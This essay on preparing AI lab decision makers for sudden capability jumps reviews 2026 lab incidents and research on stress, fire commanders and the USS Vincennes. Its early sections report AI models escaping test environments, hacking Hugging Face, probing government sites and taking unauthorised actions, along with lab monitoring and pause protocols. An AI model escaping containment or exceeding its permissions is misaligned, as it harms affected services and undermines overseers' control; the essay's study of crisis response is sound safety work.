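# Preparing AI lab decision makers to act well during sudden capability jumps

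## Sudden capability jumps and the decisions they force on an AI lab

A capability jump is a rise in what an AI model can do that is larger or faster than its developers expected. AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they have to train and test it to find out. If the result is far from the forecast, a small group of executives, researchers and security staff may have to choose within hours whether to stop a training run, who may go on using the model, and whom to tell. At that point the evidence could still have several explanations, and every option has drawbacks.

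Fire services, armies, surgical teams and emergency managers have long trained for decisions under acute stress, and psychologists have measured some of the effects of that training. There appears to be no controlled study of such training with lab staff, so we can only infer from other professions how much it would help the people who run AI labs. The strength of that inference depends on what a lab crisis is like, and the events of 2026 provide a fair amount of evidence about that.

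A sudden capability jump is an improvement that the lab did not expect. It can be a modest improvement in a dangerous skill, but a huge improvement is not a jump if the lab forecast it correctly. Outsiders have trouble identifying jumps because labs seldom publish what they expected.

### How a jump comes to light

Labs plan to detect capability jumps through evaluations, which are sets of test tasks given to a model during or after training. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards, includes a level of hacking ability called Critical. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached that level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After more testing, it confirmed this 25 days later,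 in a 1 September post titled *Path to Astra*. According to the post, Astra didn't need step-by-step human guidance to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, provided it had suitable tools and access.

That interval could grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the AI evaluation group METR, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

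A training curve can give earlier warning. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its average error, called the loss, falls as it learns. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It does not reflect what the model gains later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. So a lab that sees a surprising curve can expect a stronger model, but can't tell from the curve what the model will be better at.

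Incidents give much more specific evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of four other services. An incident like this shows what a model can do without the need for a benchmark score, and so does a discovery. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Such evidence is hard to dispute, but it arrives late, because the lab already has the dangerous result when it learns that the model could produce it.

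### What a lab has to decide, and how fast

Whichever way the news arrives, roughly the same decisions follow:

- Within minutes, whether to halt the training run or test in progress.
- Within hours, whether to restrict staff use of the model, and how to secure the findings and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy can run).
- Within days, whether to tell the government, widen the pause to other work, and withhold or limit a release.

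These time scales are approximate, but OpenAI has published a figure for the first. Its August post describes a monitoring system for training runs and evaluations in which models use tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show, within a further 30 minutes, that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the first sign of concerning activity.

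The early decisions are also easier to reverse. A lab that halts a run loses time and money but can restart it later. Halting early gives the lab more time to consider decisions it can't reverse, such as telling a government or publishing a method. This is a reason to halt quickly, even on poor evidence.

### The pause announced on 18 August

OpenAI's summer shows how such decisions fell in practice. The account comes mostly from the company, which chose what to disclose.

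- July: OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face. Immediately afterwards the company pauses the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restores a narrower route for running code "fairly quickly", then reviews the other workloads one at a time.
- 7 August: OpenAI determines that Astra may have Critical hacking ability and extends its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.
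- 18 August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remains on hold.
- 26 August: OpenAI reports that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted the next day.
- 1 September: OpenAI confirms the finding about Astra. It will release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

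OpenAI gave no start date for the two-week pause, but its use of the past tense suggests the pause was over by the time of the announcement. If so, it began by 4 August, at least three days before the determination about Astra. OpenAI would then have slowed its training because of the July incident and some preliminary evidence, before its own evaluators had reached even a provisional finding. That would be evidence that a lab will sometimes act before it is certain.

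The company's admission of 26 August suggests the opposite. By its own account, it was too slow to make decisions that were needed within minutes or hours. This is weak evidence because it comes from one incident and the company reviewed itself, but it is almost the only public evidence on whether labs act too quickly or too slowly in the first hours.

Outsiders tend to learn of these choices late. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents reported in late July prompted the pause. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Yet Anthropic had said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*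 (2026). The two statements may be compatible, but anyone comparing the labs in August would probably have concluded that only one of them had paused.

### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

The September sequence is shorter, and the gap between the narrow decision and the wide one is easier to see.

- 20 September, a Sunday: a research model gains limited internet access during a training task that should have run offline. OpenAI stops the affected run.
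- 25 September: OpenAI discloses that it is reviewing several incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. A few hours later comes the decision to halt training of its latest models, by the account of Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report.
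- 28 September: OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.
- 1 October: the pause ends.

Sources differ on when OpenAI's pause began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, counts it from 20 September, whereas Condon's report dates the decision to 25 September. A passage from OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), largely explains the difference. It says the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI therefore made two decisions, first to stop a single run and then, up to five days later, to pause most of its frontier work.

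The reason for the wider pause is also less clear than it first seemed. Condon's report mentioned the pause straight after the news about government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the separate event of 20 September. TechSpot's headline also says the "kill switch failed". If so, there may have been a delay between the order to stop and the actual stop, and the sentences quoted from OpenAI do not distinguish the time of detection from the time of either.

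OpenAI did specify that it would resume training once it had validated that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for further weaknesses). These steps brought the total to eleven days.

On 28 September, OpenAI decided to withhold its latest model, even though its annual developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives with the president were the next day. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

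### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed on 5 December

In the third case, which involved no escape, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed the findings in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the flaws do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

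- "In recent months": the models find the weaknesses. The companies "promptly" tell the US government and consult it on what to disclose and when.
- 2 December: the National Security Agency publicly urges a faster move to the newer standards.
- 5 December: the companies explain what lay behind that announcement.

By then they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards against anyone using their models to develop similar attacks, and had brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long any step took.

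In July, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES in detail, noting that they did not affect any system in use. In December, it published almost nothing about how the weaknesses work. Both cases involved much the same ability, finding flaws in ciphers, but they differed in who could get hurt. A rule based only on capability would have treated them alike.

### Capability surprises and containment incidents

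These events are of two kinds, which news coverage tends to run together. In a capability surprise, the model can do more than its developers thought. In a containment incident, the model gets past a limit that the lab set, which can happen without any new ability if the limit had a gap in it. The Astra finding and the cryptographic discoveries were capability surprises. The September event, which OpenAI said exposed a gap in its network controls, was a containment incident. The July hack was both, since the models left their test environment and then broke into well-defended companies' systems.

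The distinction between a containment incident and a capability surprise matters most after the first hour. A lab can end a containment incident by finding the gap, closing it, testing the repair and resuming work, but a capability surprise has no natural end point. Astra was as good at hacking on 1 September as it had been on 7 August, and the lab had to decide what protections would make that ability tolerable, and for whom. That decision is harder to settle in advance than a repair, and the debate over it can more easily continue indefinitely.

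The September pause is therefore good evidence of how fast a lab can stop but weak evidence of how it handles a jump. Even the clear capability findings don't fully fit the strict definition, because OpenAI had set a threshold for critical hacking ability before Astra reached it, and both companies were deliberately testing for cryptographic skill. Neither company has said whether the size of what it found was a surprise.

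### Evidence that more jumps are coming

In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The quantity is log-perplexity, the average surprise of the model at each new piece of text. For a text of N pieces it is

−(1/N) × Σ log p(piece | everything before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. From 2022 to early 2026 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, perplexity itself had been shrinking by about 2 per cent a year and then began to shrink by 14 per cent.

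This does not necessarily mean that progress in everything is seven times faster, for several reasons. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, score about the same, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which loss does not capture. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. Whether an acceleration appears can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for an earlier acceleration around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and one of its four measures showed none. That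 measure gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, the results of two years of ordinary research arrived at once. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the hypothesis to beat. It may well be right, but it would not make jumps less likely, because a lab that clears a backlog within months still has models much stronger than its last ones and little time to get used to them. The jump would surprise OpenAI's own staff less, though, since they would have known about the backlog.

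Even when a model's loss falls smoothly and as forecast, a particular skill, such as breaking ciphers, can appear without warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Together with the findings about Astra and cryptography, this is reason enough for labs to plan for the possibility of further jumps. OpenAI told the Associated Press in September that it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

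### How a lab crisis differs from a fire, a battle or an operation

Most research on decisions under stress is about firefighters, military commanders and surgeons. The comparison below is a judgement, and its last column is based on the events of 2026.

| | Fire | Battle | Surgical operation | Lab crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Minutes | Minutes to days | Seconds to hours | Minutes for the first halt, then days or weeks |
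| Feedback | Fast and visible | Patchy, and the enemy distorts it | Fast, from monitors and the patient's body | Slow and open to dispute |
| Reversibility | Low | Low | Low | High for a pause, at a price; none for a leak |
| Familiarity | High for experienced crews | Varies widely | High for routine procedures | Low, since each model is new |
| Commercial pressure | Slight | Slight | Some | Heavy |

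The lab looks most like the others in the pace row, but only for the opening decision. A fire officer would understand OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but not the 25 days spent establishing what Astra could do. Findings about choices made in seconds apply poorly to that longer period.

The analogy with firefighting is weakest on feedback and familiarity. A crew that puts water on a fire sees within moments whether it worked, and an officer with twenty years' service has seen it work hundreds of times. A lab that pauses a run may never learn whether the pause prevented anything. Few people have been through even two such episodes outside simulations, so lab executives have had little chance to learn from experience as fire commanders do.

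A lab's decision to stop is partly reversible. It can restart a run it has stopped, whereas a fire officer who pulls a crew out may lose the building. Precautions still take time and resources, though. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored.

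Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both making safety decisions while preparing for stock market listings, possibly of record size. The listings could discourage the labs from pausing, but they could also encourage it, because another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would be expensive just before a listing. No public evidence shows that the listings changed a particular decision. They do mean that investors and rivals will notice a proposed halt, whereas a surgeon who asks for a moment to think rarely faces that kind of attention.

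### Acute stress, ambiguity and effect sizes

Acute stress is the bodily and mental reaction to a demanding threat, and it lasts minutes to hours. In the September case, it would cover the Sunday when someone had to stop a run, and perhaps the evening of the 25th, but not the whole eleven days, when fatigue and argument were probably the larger burden.

A situation is ambiguous when the evidence fits several explanations and their probabilities are unclear. This differs from ordinary risk, where the odds are known, as with dice. Better access to evidence does not always remove ambiguity. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential evidence inside the company on how much AI was speeding up its research. They wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's own researchers were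 as unsure as the evaluators about how to combine it.

An effect size is a standard measure of how much a treatment changed an outcome. Suppose that one group receives training and another does not. Researchers take the difference between the two average scores and divide it by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. The result is d. A near relative, g, is d with a correction for small samples; with twenty people in all, it comes out about 4 per cent lower. Studies that measure how closely two things go together report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

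d = 2r/√(1−r²),

so an r of 0.29 corresponds to a d of about 0.6. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.6 means that the average trained person does better than about 73 per cent of untrained people. With no effect the figure would be 50 per cent.

An effect size applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. A d of 0.6 for how calm people feel is no evidence that they choose better. An effect measured on a task they have practised may also be smaller on a new one.

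## What acute stress does to individual and group judgement

In most experiments on acute stress, volunteers (usually students) go through something unpleasant for a few minutes while a control group does something dull, and then both groups take a test. In the Trier Social Stress Test, volunteers do a mock job interview and then mental arithmetic in front of a panel that gives no encouragement. In the cold pressor test, they hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes. Neither is much like learning that a model can break into well-defended networks, but both set off at least part of the same bodily reaction, and the experimenter knows exactly when it began.

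### The fast and slow stress responses

The body reacts to a threat through two systems. The fast one releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and heart rate and blood pressure rise within seconds. In the slow one, hormones from the brain cause the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol frees up energy and usually peaks twenty minutes or more after the threat begins. It also changes which genes are active, so some of its effects last for hours.

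These chemicals affect the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that people use to plan and to keep facts in mind. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* gives the usual account, in which noradrenaline and related chemicals weaken the connections between cells there and habit takes over from deliberation. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025) report in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing* that working memory suffers mainly in the first 10 minutes after stress and again after 25 minutes, which would fit a surge of noradrenaline followed by one of cortisol.

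The largest review of the subject doesn't fit this timetable well, which would give a lab a quarter of an hour of fairly clear thinking in between. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, found that the damage to working memory simply grew with the delay between stress and test. Experiments with larger rises in cortisol didn't find more damage. Even a low-dose cortisol pill raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does, yet the pills had no measurable effect on mental flexibility. Cortisol therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the timing is too uncertain for a lab to schedule decisions around it.

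### Memory, flexibility and restraint

Shields and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. A negative g in the table means stressed people did worse than the control group.

| Mental function | What it does | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeps information in mind and updates it | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switches to a new rule or way of thinking | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
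| Cognitive inhibition | Ignores distractions | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | Holds back an action one is about to take | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These are small effects. With a g of −0.20, the average stressed person still does better than about 42 per cent of unstressed people. However, the effect on working memory varied widely with the difficulty of the task. Stress made almost no difference when people had little to keep in mind (−0.05). When they had a lot, the effect was −0.30, and in the best-controlled experiments with demanding tasks it would be about −0.52. Someone at a lab who is comparing several explanations for a strange test result while deciding whom to call is probably nearer the demanding end.

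The improvement in response inhibition is evidence against the popular belief that stress makes people act rashly, but it is also the most disputed figure in the table. Dang (2017), in a commentary on the review, argued that Shields and colleagues had misclassified several tests, so the split between the two kinds of inhibition might be misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the classification followed earlier research. The flexibility result rests on only six experiments, and some newer work disagrees with it. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement, and *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* found no sign that stress impaired people's ability to adjust their attention. The working memory finding, from 34 experiments, is the most secure of the four.

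Stress also seems to make people slower to learn from results. *The Impact of Acute Stress on Learning* (Steiner, 2025), a master's thesis, pooled 17 studies and found a g of −0.31. It also analysed six studies of habit. In a typical habit experiment, people learn to press a button for a reward, then the experimenter makes the reward worthless and checks whether they keep pressing. Stressed people were more likely to persist, with an r of −0.43, which converts to a d of almost −1, about three times the largest effect in the table. An exploratory analysis of six studies is not enough to support a figure of that size, though the direction is plausible. In an AI lab, a team might similarly keep working towards a launch date after a test result has removed the reason for it.

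All of these experiments may overstate the harm. According to one leading theory, stress directs attention to whatever is causing it. In the laboratory, the cause is the ice water or the panel, so stress draws attention away from the memory test. In a real crisis, the cause is the problem people have to solve, so a narrower focus might help. Some studies of surgeons partly test this, because the stress in them comes from the operation itself.

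### Surgeons under stress

*The effects of stress on surgical performance* (Tam, Bateman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies, 15 in simulators and four in real operating theatres. In most of the simulator studies, stressed surgeons and students moved their instruments faster but less efficiently, took longer overall and made more errors. Realistic stressors, such as a simulated patient whose heart stops, impaired performance about as much as artificial ones. This gives little support to the theory that stress is harmless when it comes from the task itself.

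Three simulator studies found no clear harm from stress. Two used music and room temperature as the stressor, which was probably too mild. In the third, a simulated repair of a major artery, performance did not differ overall, although trainees with stronger bodily signs of stress tended to do worse. In one study of 18 surgeons removing a simulated gallbladder, those who showed a stress reaction made larger, less direct movements but had fewer failures such as torn vessels.

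Studies of real operations are more relevant to a lab, but their evidence is weaker. In one, a single surgeon performing 23 weight-loss and related procedures made more errors in the minutes when heart rhythm indicated stress. It's hard to tell whether the stress caused the errors or resulted from them. In another, 15 surgeons who reported more stress had poorer awareness of the situation and considered their options less well, whatever their experience. Tam and colleagues found no study that showed a causal effect of surgeons' stress on patients.

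An earlier review, *Stress in surgical educational environments* (Tjønnås, Guzmán-García and colleagues, 2022), covered 61 articles and found both good and bad effects of stress on performance, with no clear pattern. The two reviews chose their studies differently, which may explain some of the difference in their results. For labs, the findings on awareness and decision making are more useful than those on hand movements, but there are far fewer of them.

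### Risk, ambiguity and impatience

Stress may affect how clearly people think more than it changes what they want. Starcke and Brand (2016), in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty*, pooled 32 datasets from 1,829 people and found that stress made choices slightly riskier and worse (d = 0.17). The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and practically zero in other tasks.

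Later work casts doubt on even this small effect. *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) lists 16 earlier experiments with similar methods. Five found more risk taking, three found less, five found no effect, and in the other three the direction depended on timing, sex or the type of gamble. Parslow and Rose suspected that participants' mistakes explained some of the disagreement. If researchers only count safe choices, someone who sometimes picks the wrong option by accident can look more cautious than a careful person with the same taste for risk. Only two of the 16 studies had even partly dealt with this problem.

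Their own preregistered experiment did take mistakes into account. In it, 194 people went through either a group version of the Trier test or a control task, then chose between pairs of coin-toss gambles. Stress had no significant effect on risk taking overall. An experiment of this size could reliably detect a d of about 0.47, so it could easily have missed one of 0.17, although a supplementary Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) also found no effect, with 120 people.

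Lab leaders facing a capability jump don't know the odds, so ambiguity matters more to them than ordinary risk, where the odds are known. There is very little research on how stress affects choices under ambiguity. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) tested 75 people and found that stress didn't change how strongly they avoided gambles with unknown odds. Stress doesn't seem to make people more impatient either. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies and found that stress didn't increase people's preference for money now over more money later.

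On the whole, the evidence suggests that stress makes people process information worse but changes their preferences little. A lab would then have more reason to simplify the information that reaches its leaders than to worry that stress will make them take bigger risks. Regret may be an exception. *Acute stress amplifies experienced and anticipated regret in counterfactual decision-making* reports an experiment with 60 people in which those under stress felt worse when they saw what another choice would have brought, and more often chose so as to avoid regret. If that holds for executives, it might contribute to stalling when every option is bad, but this is one small study with small stakes.

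### Challenge and threat

Two people in the same emergency can react quite differently. According to the biopsychosocial model of challenge and threat, this is because each person judges, often without noticing, whether their resources are enough for the demands of the situation. Resources include skill, knowledge and support from others, while demands include danger, effort and uncertainty. Someone who feels equal to the demands is in a challenge state, in which the heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels widen. Someone who doesn't is in a threat state, in which the vessels tighten, the heart pumps little more blood than before, and the cortisol response lasts longer.

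*The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 studies with 7,418 participants. People in a challenge state performed slightly better. The correlation with performance was 0.16 when people reported how they judged the situation, and between 0.06 and 0.10 when researchers measured the heart and blood vessels. The weakest of these correlations was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a d of about 0.32 and accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in performance. In a new setting the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.13 and 0.43, so in some settings a challenge state might be associated with worse performance.

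Even the small correlation may not reflect cause and effect. Good players know they are good, so they feel up to a match and also tend to win it. Experiments that deliberately change people's state can separate the effect of state from that of skill, but only five of the 62 studies did this directly, and individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In one, every elite junior cricketer who received challenge instructions completed a batting task, but only one who received threat instructions did. In a preregistered study of 300 esports players, there was no detectable link between state and performance after two weeks of training in how to think about stress.

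The participants' average age was 21.7, and the most common tasks were mathematics, video games, throwing and exams, so executives with decades of experience may react differently. A capability jump would probably still put them in a threat state, because uncertainty is high and hardly anyone has been through one before. Training might change that state, but these correlations give little reason to expect that changing it alone would greatly improve decisions.

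### What happens to groups

A lab's leaders will rarely decide alone. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to a threat in much the same way. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control shifts to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both changes make them more likely to fall back on the response they have learned best. "Threat" here means a danger to vital interests, not the bodily state that Hase and colleagues studied.

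The argument is plausible, but it came from a review of older research, not new data. The pattern is not always harmful, because a group that quickly falls back on a well-learned response will do well if that response is the right one. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that rigidity becomes a problem in emergencies that are new or very large, which need flexibility and creativity. In a lab, stopping a run could become a well-learned response. A decision about who may use a model like Astra would suffer more if the leadership stopped listening to the people who had run the tests, because no well-learned response could settle it.

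Nobody has established how often this happens. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025), a review of the research that followed the original paper, still listed as open questions, more than forty years after that paper, which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. Threat-rigidity is a reasonable warning for a lab, but there is no pooled effect size to compare with those for individuals.

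In *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?*, Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) gave small teams a decision task with and without added stress. Under stress, members thought less about the team and more about their own part, and teams whose members did so performed worse. It seems more likely that they lost track of what their colleagues needed to know than that they became selfish. *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 2,197 people, found no overall effect of stress on how generously people behaved in economic games.

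### The USS Vincennes

A well-known example of a command team facing ambiguous data under stress is the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military planes. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. It did not answer their radio warnings, and the ship shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard.

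The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". In Fogarty's account, a brief, misleading radio signal convinced key members of the crew that they were tracking an F-14, and they then fitted later data to that belief. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, but this did not change the outcome.

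The inquiry provides limited support for the stress explanation. Nobody measured the crew's stress. Fogarty inferred it from the gap between what the recordings showed and what the crew remembered and reported. Calm people also fit data to their expectations, and this crew had received warnings of possible attacks. The equipment made matters worse because the large displays didn't show altitude, which the inquiry recommended adding. Later analysts pointed to another possible cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was descending, so someone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

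A rough comparison is David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, USS Sides. He later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. His ship was not in the gunfight, so stress could explain why the two captains judged differently, but so could their temperaments or what their crews had told them.

For labs, the case is a better guide to the first half-hour than to anything later. A team checking whether an alarm is false has to read ambiguous logs under time pressure, and the first confident explanation may shape how the team reads the rest. But a single incident can't show how often stress leads to such errors.

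### Crises that last for days

Nearly all the experiments above used stressors that lasted minutes and tested participants within an hour or two, so they provide very little evidence about anything as long as OpenAI's eleven-day pause. Sleep loss is probably the better-studied danger over that length of time.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on people who had gone up to two days without sleep. Lapses of simple attention rose sharply (g = −0.78), but the accuracy of reasoning hardly fell (g = −0.13, which could be chance). A tired executive might therefore miss a line in a report but still reason well about what they had read.

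In the second and third days of a crisis, a lab has to revise its views as new results come in, and sleepless people do this badly. Harrison and Horne (1999), in *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making*, kept ten people awake for 36 hours and had them run a company in a business game. The players could still reason critically about a text, but when the market changed they stuck to plans that no longer worked. Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, kept 13 people awake for 62 hours and compared them with 13 rested ones. Everyone learned which numbers to respond to, and then the experimenters reversed the rule. The rested group largely learned the new rule, while the sleepless group hardly did. Both samples are small, but their results are consistent.

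Executives are more likely to sleep badly for a fortnight than to stay awake for 62 hours. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 days. By the end, those on six hours or less had cognitive deficits as large as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep, but they did not feel much sleepier than they had after the first few days. Leaders who have to judge for themselves when they are too tired to decide would therefore probably speak up too late, so a rota set beforehand would be safer.

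## How experienced commanders decide, and how to train a check before action

Most volunteers in the stress experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Fire commanders also work under stress, but they have dealt with many fires and seem to decide differently. In 1985 the US Army funded a small team under the psychologist Gary Klein to find out how they do it. Decision theory at the time assumed that people list their options, score each one against several criteria and pick the best. Klein's team doubted that anyone could do this at a fire, and expected commanders to compare only two options.

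*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident, and the interviewers then went back through it with them to find moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156. At 127 of these, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what that type called for. Officers compared options at only 18 and had to invent a response at the other 11. They made 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute.

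The officers didn't feel they had been making decisions. When the interviewers asked what else they could have done, most officers couldn't think of anything, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried.

### The recognition-primed decision

Klein and his colleagues called this five-step pattern the recognition-primed decision. The commander takes the first workable action that a familiar situation brings to mind, without comparing options.

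1. **Cues.** The commander notices features of the scene, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy feel to the roof.
2. **Recognition.** The cues match a type of situation the commander knows. With the match come a goal, an idea of what is causing the trouble and an expectation of what should happen next.
3. **One candidate action.** The usual response to that type of situation comes to mind first.
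4. **Mental simulation.** If there is time and any doubt, the commander imagines carrying out the action here, looking for a hitch. If there is one, the commander adjusts the action, or drops it and considers the next.
5. **Action.** The commander gives the order and watches whether events match the expectation.

In one of the incidents, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters were holding on to her. The officer first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that it would endanger everyone. A second standard device had the same fault. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind, so he ordered one. He had considered the ideas one at a time, all in less than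 a minute.

The belt failed because it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Taking the first option that passes a mental test is fast, but the test catches only the problems the commander can imagine, and the commander stops looking once an option passes, even if a better one exists.

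The expectation in the second step can matter as much as the action. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the usual pattern.

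All of this evidence comes from the commanders' memories, and some of the incidents were more than five years old. The team did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike, or try to establish whether the decisions were right. Even so, researchers have found the same pattern in other fields, and Klein later listed military command and the management of offshore oil installations among them.

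One incident was much more like a lab crisis than the others. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for a week, several fire departments had to work together, and at first nobody was clearly in charge. None of the local officers had seen anything like it. People compared options or had to invent one at 12 of the 22 decision points in this incident, compared with 17 of 134 in all the others. Klein and colleagues suspected that the comparing had more to do with working in groups than with how any one officer thought. Whatever the reason, the officers relied much less on recognition in this unfamiliar situation, and they eventually had to bring in consultants.

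### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out two conditions that must both hold before an intuitive judgement deserves trust:

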